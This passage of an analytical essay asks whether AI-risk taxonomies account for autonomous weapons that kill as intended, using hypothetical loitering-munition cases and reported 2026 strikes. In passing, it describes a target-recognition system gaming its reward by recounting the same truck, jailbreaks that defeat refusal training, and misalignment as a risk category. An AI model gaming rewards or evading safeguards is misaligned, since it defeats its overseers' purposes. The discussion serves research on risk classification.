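In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The mission counted 157 dead, and Washington did not answer its three letters. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the investigators said that US forces had acted recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. A reckless attacker need not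 want anyone to die, so the attack on the school can be both a war crime and, as the safety standards use the term, an accident.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 probably involved an autonomous weapon. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The *New York Times* reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone responsible, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian experts said that code on the computer showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise. They believe that an operator sends the drone towards a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks its own final target, perhaps a propane tank.

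The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, and Meduza gives no Russian response. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

That drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), and the fragments killed people nearby. The crash was presumably a malfunction, since the operators had no reason to attack a wall, but whether the deaths were unintended depends on what the operators wanted. If they wanted only to destroy fuel, the deaths were a side effect that anyone attacking a petrol station should foresee. If they wanted to terrorise the city, they caused the kind of harm they intended, though not in the way they had planned.

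A weapon can therefore fail and still cause intended harm. Under the terror explanation, the crash would not be a mishap by the American definition, despite the malfunction. The recovered code could show what the designers programmed the drone to look for, but not why the operators chose a petrol station.

### A reading that gives consistent answers

"Unintended" can be applied consistently only if a definition settles what intending means and whose intention counts. Intending is better defined narrowly, so that a harm is intended only if someone aims at it, as an end or a means, under the description that gave them a reason to attack. All other harm is unintended, including harm they predicted or knowingly risked.

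The best candidate is the intention of whoever has authority over the particular use, normally the commander and the government above them. The designer's intentions are too general to classify a single strike. If the operator's intention decided, an unauthorised attack would fall outside safety, even though good design can help prevent such attacks. Using the intention of those in authority instead puts an operator who attacks protesters without orders in the same position as a hacker, whose interference the British standard already covers.

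Read this way, the exclusion is much narrower than the phrase "a weapon that works as intended" suggests. It excludes harm to the tank crew from AI safety, but not harm to bystanders, the men Lavender wrongly listed or the children in Minab. In the mass launch (case 5), it excludes the intended deaths in each strike, but not the extra deaths from a war that became easier to start, unless the government wanted that war and bought the munitions to make it possible.

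Applying this reading still requires evidence of what commanders and governments wanted, and they usually control that evidence. They also have an interest in the answer, because under this reading an attack on protesters falls under AI safety if an operator acts alone but not if the government orders it.

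## Where classifications of AI risk place a weapon that works

Few classifications of AI risk depend on what the people with authority over a system wanted. Some depend on what the developer wanted, some on whether the user was malicious, and others on the cause of the risk or the kind of damage. The choice of criterion determines whether the deaths of the tank crew hit by the loitering munition count as an AI risk, though it hardly matters for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

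### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses a great deal. They described accident risks as involving harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", and misuse risks as arising when people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. They added structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations between actors, even if nothing fails and nobody misuses it.

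The historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start and widen the war. The trains ran as designed. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A war could start this way even if neither state used autonomous weapons.

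One way to distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risk is to ask whose behaviour would have to change to prevent harm. Preventing misuse requires changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while preventing an accident requires a more careful or competent engineer. With structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour does little to reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

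The mass launch (case 5) is a good example of structural risk, because another government with the same cheap munitions would face the same temptation. Structure can also explain why anyone builds the weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

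The strike on the tank crew (case 1) is harder to classify. The munition behaved as intended, so there was no accident, and the strike was misuse only if it was unethical. A soldier defending a country against invasion would deny that it was unethical, and the crew's government might insist that it was. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the strike and still classify it differently. The same is true of the harm to the bystanders (case 3). The attack on the protesters (case 4) is misuse whoever ordered it, because the definition does not depend on what the developer or the government wanted.

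The ambulance (case 2) is an accident, but accidents can have structural causes. Investigators found that the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. An army that cut short the testing of its munition because the enemy was already using one would similarly be trading safety for competitive advantage.

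Because of such overlaps, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structure mainly as a perspective rather than a category. Any risk can be examined for the incentives behind it, so they see little sense in asking what proportion of AI risk is structural. They also point out that AI can contribute to harms it does not directly cause. If a state goes to war because it has cheap autonomous munitions, the people killed by its ordinary artillery also died partly because of AI.

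A comment under their post suggests borrowing the grades of fault that lawyers use: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of a side effect), negligence (a risk the person should have known about) and accident. These grades fit the harms the munition causes better than a choice between accident and misuse. The bystanders' deaths come under oblique intent, and wrong strikes by a system with a known error rate come under recklessness. The strike on the ambulance was an accident or negligence, depending on how well the army had tested the software. But the comment treats intent as roughly the same thing as misuse, so the harm to the tank crew is no easier to classify.

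Others disagree about whether calling a disaster an "accident" excuses anyone. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk, took the post to mean that disasters caused by negligence are not accidents, even if nobody intends them. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

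### Harm that the developer did not want

Shah later led the writing of Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which the plan takes to mean AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas of risk, which they say apply to AI in general:

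- **Misuse:** the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will have harmful consequences, which the developer did not intend.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

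Misuse, misalignment and mistakes are all categories of harm that the developer did not intend. The munition's developer intended it to destroy tanks with people inside, so the crew's deaths fit none of these categories. The deaths are not a structural risk either, because the operator could have prevented them by not launching.

Whether the attack on the protesters counts as misuse also depends on the developer's intent. By this definition, it is misuse if a company built the munition for use against tanks, but not if a state arsenal built it to put down protests, even though the protesters die in both cases and the state's conduct is arguably worse.

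The bystanders' deaths fit the definition of a mistake well, even though the commander knew about the people in the street, because the definition considers only what the system knew and what the developer intended. The munition's software had no information about those people, and the developer did not want them dead. The mass launch is structural if rivals armed with the same munitions would have started the war anyway. If one president chose war expecting few losses, changing that president's mind would have prevented it, so the launch is not structural.

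Shah and colleagues would probably not be troubled by these results. They describe their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and group risks by the measures that would reduce them. For misuse, these measures include restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and monitoring for bad actors. An army would be one of the vetted users, so neither measure would help the tank crew. Their plan also addresses harm on a scale that significantly damages humanity, and a single strike does far less harm than that.

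Their advice on mistakes is more useful for the munition, even though they leave mistakes out of the plan's scope. They suggest making systems more capable, deploying them in stages, adding shields that verify an action is safe, and avoiding situations with extreme stakes. A shield for the munition might be a second program that looks for medical markings before the dive, but an army would find it harder to avoid extreme stakes.

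### Failures and attacks

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* draws a stricter division, defining safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message. If noise on the line corrupts it, a simple checksum will reveal the damage. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could alter the message on purpose and recompute the checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

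Suppose Alice's message is an order to kill someone. The checksum and the secret key would both help the right order reach Bob, but neither would make the victim safer. The strike on the tank is similar, since its outcome was intended and nobody attacked the software.

Better security could even make the crew's position worse. If they painted their tank with a pattern that made the munition classify it as a bus, they would be the adversary, and an engineer who fixed the weakness would be improving AI security. The paper also counts malicious insiders as adversaries. This would include an operator who attacked protesters without orders, but not one who did so on government orders. The British safety standard draws the same distinction.

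*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, sensibly separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". Imagining what an attacker might do takes different training from measuring error rates. But its category for security and misuse also includes "intentional harmful use of AI capabilities", which is broad enough to cover the tank crew.

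*AI and International Security*, a 2023 report by Puscas from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides the military risks of AI into two groups, neither of which is specifically about weapons that work as intended. Risks of the technology itself concern safety, cybersecurity and the way people work with machines. Risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation and proliferation.

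Safety risks here come from the limits of AI systems, and Puscas writes that safety failures "are unintended". In one hypothetical case, designers reward a target-recognition system for every military truck it detects, and it learns to circle the same truck and count it repeatedly. The strike on the ambulance also counts as a safety failure, since Puscas lists distributional shift among the causes of unintended failure. Human-machine risks include accidents that happen even when the equipment performs as desired, for instance because an operator trusts it too much.

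Escalation is a separate risk that can be "intended or inadvertent", and it covers the mass launch. The report's diagram lists autonomous weapons under proliferation, beside weapons of mass destruction. These categories cover the risks that the munition may proliferate or may widen a war, but there is no separate category for the deaths of the people it was built to kill.

This fits the report's purpose of preparing for talks on confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information that reduce mistrust between states. Two hostile governments may both want to avoid a war that starts by mistake, but they are much less likely to agree that their weapons should not kill enemy soldiers. Puscas also leaves open whether deploying a fully autonomous weapon is misuse, calling it an example of AI's "(mis)use".

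### Classifications that include deliberate weapons

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of earlier classifications into a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A 2025 version contained 1,612 risks from 65 sources. The repository sorts each risk by subject and, separately, by cause. Under cause, it records whether the source presented the risk as intentional.

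Its subject categories do include working weapons. One covers using AI to develop new weapons, enhance existing ones such as lethal autonomous weapons, or cause mass harm with them. This category belongs to the domain "Malicious actors & misuse", while malfunctions belong to "AI system safety, failures & limitations". Harm to the tank crew therefore falls under a heading that implies the attacking army is malicious, and outside the domain with "safety" in its name.

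Slattery and colleagues define intent more broadly than the narrow reading of intention does, counting a risk as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The commander expected that trying to destroy the tank would kill the bystanders, so their deaths would count as intentional.

Of the risks in the 2025 version, 34% were intentional and 35% unintentional, and the intent behind the rest was unclear from the sources. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared in 57% of the documents, and unreliable performance in 56%. So people who write about AI risk, as a group, cover intended harm as well as accidents. They pay less attention to competition between developers or states, which made up 1% of the risks.

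Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts AI systems by how they became dangerous: on purpose, by mistake, because of their environment, or through changes they made to themselves. Each can happen before or after deployment. Yampolskiy calls intentionally malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, and names robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons as the main systems of this kind.

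Yampolskiy argues that deliberate danger is the worst kind and the hardest to defend against, because someone who builds a dangerous system on purpose can include every other kind of unsafe feature. Sceptics who regard the dangers of AI as avoidable side effects of poor design also have no answer to a system designed to be dangerous. But these are reasons to study malevolent design in general, and an army would say that its weapon is not malevolent. Yampolskiy recognises this difficulty and says that safety research needs a way to tell malevolent AI from what is "merely an incrementally more effective military weapon system".

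Under Yampolskiy's classification, the munition is dangerous on purpose before deployment in all five cases. An operator who uses it against protesters adds a deliberate danger after deployment, and the misclassification of the ambulance adds a mistake. None of the categories describes the incentives behind the mass launch.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) emphasises incentives and divides the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It discusses autonomous weapons under the AI race, as a product of competition between states. That category fits the mass launch. Competition can also explain why an army owns the munition that killed the tank crew, but a country with no rivals in AI could fire the same weapon with the same result.

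Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, avoid the problem by sorting risks by what they damage. They study AI systems that act in the physical world, and divide the risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones. A death is physical harm regardless of who wanted it, so the tank crew, the people in the ambulance, the bystanders and the protesters all fall into the same category. But the category does not indicate whether an engineer, a court or a diplomat should deal with the problem. Perlo and colleagues also name "malicious use" as a source of physical harm, which again raises the question of whether an army at war is malicious.

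### When everyone responsible wants the harm

The table shows where each case fits when the definitions are read literally. "None" means that no category clearly applies.

| Classification | Tank crew (1) | Ambulance (2) | Bystanders (3) | Protesters (4) | Mass launch (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, if unethical | Accident | Misuse, if unethical | Misuse | Structure |
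| Shah and colleagues | None | Mistake | Mistake | Misuse, if the developer did not intend it | Structural, if one leader could not have prevented it |
| *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | None | Safety | Safety, if foreseen harm is unintended | Security, if the operator acts alone | None |
| Puscas | None | Safety | None | None | Escalation |
| Slattery and colleagues | Malicious actors and misuse | System failures | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious actors and misuse |
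| Yampolskiy | On purpose | On purpose, plus a mistake | On purpose | On purpose | On purpose |

Every classification has a category for the harm to the ambulance. The harm to the tank crew is harder to classify. An accident requires behaviour that somebody responsible did not want, and misuse requires a user who defies the developer, the rules or ethics. Everyone responsible for the munition wanted the tank destroyed, so the strike was not an accident. Unless it was unethical, a classification that includes only accidents and misuse has no category for it.

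Structural risk explains why states build and launch such weapons, but not how to classify a single successful strike. Calling the strike misuse classifies it, but also passes moral judgment on the war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that human misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended", but still calls the result misuse. A neutral category, such as "harm from authorised use", would cover the harm to the tank crew without implying that the army did wrong. Whether safety researchers should take responsibility for that category is a separate question.

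### How 272 experts ranked weapons

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks, used the MIT repository's categories. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

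The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For each one in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The deaths of one tank crew would fall in the middle level, which covered 1 to 99 casualties. Only something like the mass launch could reach the catastrophic level.

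Weapons and cyberattacks scored an average of 3.49 out of 5 if governments and companies carried on as before, level with dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics at the top of the ranking. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval about 15% to 28%), or 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

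All the experts, whatever their field, also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%.

These percentages are averages of personal judgments. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Still, the ranking is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk consider weapons part of their subject.

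It is much weaker evidence that they worry about weapons that work as intended, because the category combined state programmes for autonomous weapons with cyberattacks, biological weapons and lone criminals using ordinary AI tools. An expert who feared only that a terrorist would make a virus could have given the category the same score as one who feared a state's use of autonomous weapons.

Saeri and colleagues describe the category as people "deliberately using or misusing AI as a tool", and give deploying autonomous weapons as one example. That wording covers the army's strike on the tank without calling it misuse. A summary by MIT's Sloan business school shortens the phrase to "deliberately misusing AI", which covers the strike only if deploying an autonomous weapon is always misuse.

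## Whether intended harm and accidents belong in one field

A category for harm from authorised use would classify the tank crew's deaths, but somebody would still have to work on such harm. Safety researchers have three main arguments for leaving that work to others: they lack the remedies for intended harm, taking it on could damage cooperation between rival states, and it could make the word "safety" so broad that it meant very little. Each argument depends on two or three premises, which are easier to judge one at a time.

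### Different remedies

1. Testing and better design prevent accidents.

This is true of the loitering munition. Training its software on more pictures of ambulances would probably prevent some mistaken strikes. But law prevents accidents too. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes aviation safety as partly the result of enforcing strict standards and making operators follow procedures. It adds that an American company whose AI model had no safeguards could be liable for the harm it caused, which gives companies a reason to test.

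2. Law and politics prevent intended harm.

This is hard to dispute for the tank crew. The munition already does what the army ordered, so testing would not save them, but a ban, a ceasefire or a decision not to launch would.

Engineering can reduce other intended harm, and some measures work against both accidents and deliberate attacks. One is to have a person approve every strike. Someone who looks carefully at the camera image can stop the attack on the ambulance and also refuse to attack protesters. Approval does little to protect the tank crew, because the person approving the strike wants the tank destroyed. It can also become a formality, as it reportedly did with Lavender.

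Limits on access also help prevent both accidents and intended harm. If two officers had to unlock the target description together, an untrained operator could not change it by mistake, and a malicious one could not easily change it on purpose. The lock would not stop a government that commanded both officers.

AI models that refuse harmful requests are a third example. Qi and colleagues list refusal under safety, as part of aligning a model with human values. Developers collect examples of prohibited requests and train the model to be less likely to answer them. This helps whether the user is curious or wants to hurt somebody. A determined user can often get around the training with a jailbreak, an input written to defeat a model's safeguards.

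Jailbreaks illustrate how preventing attacks differs from preventing accidents. Engineers guard against accidents by estimating how often each failure will occur and trying to reduce the average loss, but for attacks they have to consider the largest loss an opponent could cause, because an opponent will look for the weakest point. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million might happen every time when an attacker controls the conditions.

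For example, a certain pattern of reflective tape might make the munition's software mistake a bus for a tank. If one bus in a million has the pattern by chance, a fleet of munitions that flies over 100,000 buses has about a 10% chance of encountering it. Someone who wanted to kill bus passengers could tape the pattern onto twenty buses and expect the software to misidentify all twenty. An engineer who measured only the average error rate would miss this danger.

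Neither method would help the tank crew. Accidents and attacks on a system call for different methods, but engineers can do something about both. Law and politics are the main remedies only for the tank crew, the mass launch, and a government-ordered attack on protesters, all cases in which the people in charge of the weapon have approved its use.

3. Problems with different remedies need different fields.

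Specialisation has clear advantages. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* argues that a firm distinction between safety and security helps funders decide how much to spend on each kind of risk. Some American funders already make this distinction. The National Science Foundation excluded research on defending systems against adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such research under a separate programme.

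A shared label can also lead developers to neglect security, because those who think of it as part of safety may believe they have already dealt with it. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five in a discussion of AI security problems.

But separate fields leave gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for the safety of medical devices, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Legislation in 2022 made this compulsory. Until then, a manufacturer could have tested an insulin pump thoroughly for faults without asking whether a stranger could take control of it.

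Qi and colleagues conclude that people who manage AI risk must explicitly cover both safety and security, while drawing on separate expertise in each. They are not writing about military use, and the broader field could just as well be called "AI risk management". Still, road safety includes car designers, traffic police and the legislators who set speed limits, even though their remedies differ. Different remedies are a good reason for specialist teams and separate budgets, but a weak reason to define safety risk in a way that excludes intended harm.

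### Agreement between rivals

4. Rivals who will not discuss banning weapons may still cooperate to prevent accidents.

The history of nuclear weapons supports this. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because sharing security techniques could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, cites Cold War cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States wanted its competitor to be safer because that was in its own interest.

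A recent agreement fits the same pattern. After a September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Neither measure required either country to give up any weapons.

Rivalry complicates even this kind of cooperation. RAND warns that if the United States helps to make China's AI safer, it could also advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that it may be wiser to discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting than technical matters. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies four potential risks of working with a rival on technical safety and assesses each of four research areas against them. For example,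 a technique that helped the munition's software tell ambulances from tanks would probably also help it find tanks, so an army would hesitate to give the technique to an enemy.

The nuclear precedent also covers intended harm. A permissive action link guards against an officer or a thief who wants to use the weapon without permission, and any harm they caused would be intended. The two superpowers shared an interest in preventing unauthorised use, whether deliberate or not.

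Rivals sometimes discuss limits on authorised use as well. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and an attack by a single loitering munition might well not count as "major". The understanding is a long way from a ban, and both governments may want it mainly to avoid starting a war by mistake. But it concerns how they may use weapons that work as intended, which they were supposedly unwilling to discuss.

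5. Rivals would cooperate less if AI safety also covered intended harm.

The argument assumes that how researchers define AI safety affects what governments can negotiate, and there is little evidence for this. Diplomats decide what each agreement covers. Officials could use the new US–China channel to discuss a drone that had strayed over a border whether or not researchers counted the intended killing of tank crews as part of AI safety. Nuclear negotiators treated safety and security separately, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

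The wording of an agreement matters. Chinese and Russian each use a single word, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues worry that the United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety" that includes security, surprising governments used to discussing the two separately. Negotiators can avoid this confusion by listing the risks an agreement covers. They would have to do so even if every English-speaking researcher adopted the narrow definition, because the distinction could disappear in translation.

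A more serious worry is that safety researchers could lose the trust of their own armed forces. Officers who came to see them as campaigners against weapons might stop showing them test results, including the ones that would reveal the problem with ambulances. This seems plausible, and it is a good reason for someone who audits weapons to stay out of campaigns to ban them. But researchers who never need an army's cooperation could study intended harm without putting anyone's access at risk.

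### Dilution

6. A term that covers every harm guides nobody.

Fearnley and Habli use concept creep, an idea from psychology, to examine how AI safety has widened. Nick Haslam introduced the idea in 2016 to describe the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm, such as trauma and prejudice. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of things, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases.

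Some researchers start from safety science's definition of safety, which covers harm to human health, property and the environment. They find that AI safety has crept beyond this definition, horizontally to cover systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to cover emotional wellbeing.

Fearnley and Habli explicitly avoid judging whether the widening of the concept of safety is progress or decline. A wider concept encourages more thorough risk assessment and may lead developers to specify which harms their safety cases address. But it has divided the field into factions, and it may help companies pass off general improvements in their models as safety advances. They warn that the concept could become "operationally meaningless" if everything is a safety issue, but that a very narrow concept could exclude real harms.

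*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) argues for adding psychological harm to AI safety but leaving out systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, because safety engineers cannot identify and rate them with existing methods. Systemic harms develop slowly and indirectly, and they depend on politics and culture. The journalist Reed Albergotti makes a similar point in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), where he asks readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

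The word "safety" probably would not help a funder or an engineer decide what to do first if it referred to every bad effect of AI. But its meaning is unstable even when weapons are left out. The forum post *alignment and safety part one*, by a long-time member of the field, quotes a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that the same researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier.

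7. Covering intended harm would stretch the term that far.

Concept creep gives this premise little support. Fearnley and Habli start from a definition that does not mention intention, and death is one of its central examples of harm. Counting harm to the tank crew would therefore not add a new kind of harm or a milder one. It would expand the definition only if the starting definition were limited to unintended harm, as it is in the military standards.

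Intention comes up only in passing in their paper. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. They later applied it to unintentional acts as well. Widening the 2016 definition of AI accidents to cover intended harm would be the opposite change, since that definition requires harm to be unintended. In a passage about systemic injustice, the paper also quotes a list of AI safety harms from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The list includes "misuse by bad actors", but the paper does not discuss whether intended harm belongs on it.

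The objections in *Risk of What?* do not exclude the tank crew's deaths either, since those are physical, immediate and easy to count. The objections do apply to the mass launch, where the additional deaths depend on political decisions that are hard to predict.

One method that Fearnley and colleagues recommend, the bow-tie diagram, would still be awkward to apply to the strike on the tank. An engineer puts an undesired event in the centre, its causes and the ways to prevent them on the left, and its consequences and the ways to limit them on the right. This is straightforward for the ambulance. For the tank, the engineer would first have to ask who considers the event undesired, because an army at war wants to cause some physical harm. That is an exception to the wide agreement that physical harm is undesirable, which is why Fearnley and colleagues call it a "politically neutral focal point"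 for regulation.

The dilution argument is therefore stronger on political grounds than on the meaning of the word. Albergotti reports fears that AI safety would lose support as it took in divisive subjects such as bias and diversity. Someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee worried that AI safety could become synonymous with what conservatives regard as "woke AI", even though it also covered less political problems such as biological weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that AI could cause human extinction, wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making bank loans fair. Autonomous weapons are probably at least as divisive as fairness in bank loans, and a government safety institute that criticised its own country's drones might soon lose its budget.

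Even so, Albergotti draws the line in a different place from the exclusion. He would let the same people work on preventing accidental nuclear war and on stopping criminals from making biological weapons, although the criminals intend harm. He wants to keep both separate from work on matters such as the diversity of computer-generated images.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that work on AI safety had always used a broad definition and that others were trying to narrow it. Whoever is right about the history, leaving weapons out of AI safety to avoid controversy is also a political choice that suits the governments that own such weapons.

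### The case for a single field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the opposite approach. Their definition, which they call the Safety Conception, is that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They are less interested in how people currently use the term than in which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They set two tests for a good one:

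- It should explain what makes typical AI safety research a single field.
- It should help to reduce the harms that AI systems cause.

On the first test, they point out that philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power has little obvious connection with technical work on detecting unusual inputs. The aim of reducing harm unites the two. A concept of AI safety limited to future catastrophes or engineering methods would leave out research that clearly belongs.

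For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and consults experts solely by how much they can reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. The second and third will probably prevent less harm, because they will automatically give low priority to some useful projects and ignore some useful experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that any way of setting priorities other than the first community's would have the same defect. They name "state warfare" among the catastrophic harms that the field should cover.

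Excluding intended harm looks like another restriction of this kind. If a researcher found a cheap way to make wars fought with autonomous munitions less likely, a field limited to unintended harm would give the project low priority, however many lives it might save.

But Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not test the exclusion. They treat the 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues as evidence that something like the Safety Conception is already common, without commenting on its use of "unintended".

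They also consider how a field's definition affects its priorities and its choice of experts, but not how it affects outsiders' willingness to cooperate. If a broader field lost funding or access to armies, it might prevent less harm despite having better priorities. By their own second test, that would count against the Safety Conception. The evidence for such losses is weak, but they are possible, so a narrower field would not *necessarily* prevent less harm.

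It is harder to decide what counts as harm. In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that AI safety work assumes that the outcome it tries to prevent is harmful, and that work challenging this assumption often falls outside the field. They also say that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. The assumption is reasonable when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but people disagree about whether a lawful strike on a tank is harmful overall. The army that launched the munition may believe that destroying the tank saved a town, while the crew's government sees only the loss of its soldiers.

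One possible answer is that a death harms the person who dies, whether or not it is justified. Habli's example of surgery supports this, since a surgeon can still try to make a justified incision smaller. Similarly, a researcher could look for ways to stop a tank without killing the people inside, and would not have to take sides in the war.

That answer is enough to bring harm to the tank crew into the field, but it does not settle how much priority preventing that harm should get. A device that disabled loitering munitions in flight would save the crews of invading tanks, but it might lead to the deaths of people in the town they were attacking. To rank the project by how much harm it prevents, researchers would have to estimate how many people would die with and without it, and decide whether an invader's death counts as much as a defender's. The Safety Conception leaves such questions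 about legitimacy to other fields, so a safety field that included state warfare would need to rely on lawyers and political philosophers for some of its most important judgments.

### Authorised and unauthorised harm

Most AI safety work, including the International AI Safety Report and Google DeepMind's safety plan, already deals with some harm that people intend. Legislators also use "safety" broadly. According to Fearnley and colleagues, the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message the sender knows is false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm.

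This suggests an objection to the exclusion. If safety researchers already work on harm intended by criminals or terrorists, they cannot leave out the tank crew simply because somebody intended the deaths. In practice, they seem to distinguish between unauthorised and authorised harm, and permissive action links and limits on access are based on the same distinction.

If a militia stole a munition and destroyed a tank with it, many safety researchers would call this misuse and consider it part of their subject, but they would not if the army that owned the munition destroyed the same tank. In both cases the crew dies and the attackers intended it. The only difference is that the army had permission. Anyone who defends excluding the army's attack therefore has to explain why permission matters so much, and the meaning of "safety" does not explain it.

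It also matters whose permission counts. If a government's order is enough, AI safety doesn't cover its attack on protesters, which is hard to accept. If the order must also be lawful, AI safety covers that attack and any strike that turns out to be a war crime. But courts may take years to decide, if they ever do, and until then researchers would have to make their own legal judgment or accept the government's.

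The best reply is that safety researchers leave authorised harm alone because other people are responsible for it and have a better claim to judge it. In a democracy, the people who decide to use force answer to voters, parliament and the courts, and they are bound by the law of war. AI researchers are not elected and have no special standing to overrule a government that is defending its territory. But when they stop a militia or a hacker, they do not overrule any legitimate decision. Fearnley and Habli do not discuss weapons, but they note that boundaries between fields can help to allocate responsibility.

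This defence of authority is reasonable, but it depends on the other institutions doing their job. It is much stronger for an elected government resisting an invasion than for one that orders an attack on protesters and controls the courts that might object. It is also weaker where governments keep the results of strikes secret or where AI laws exempt military systems.

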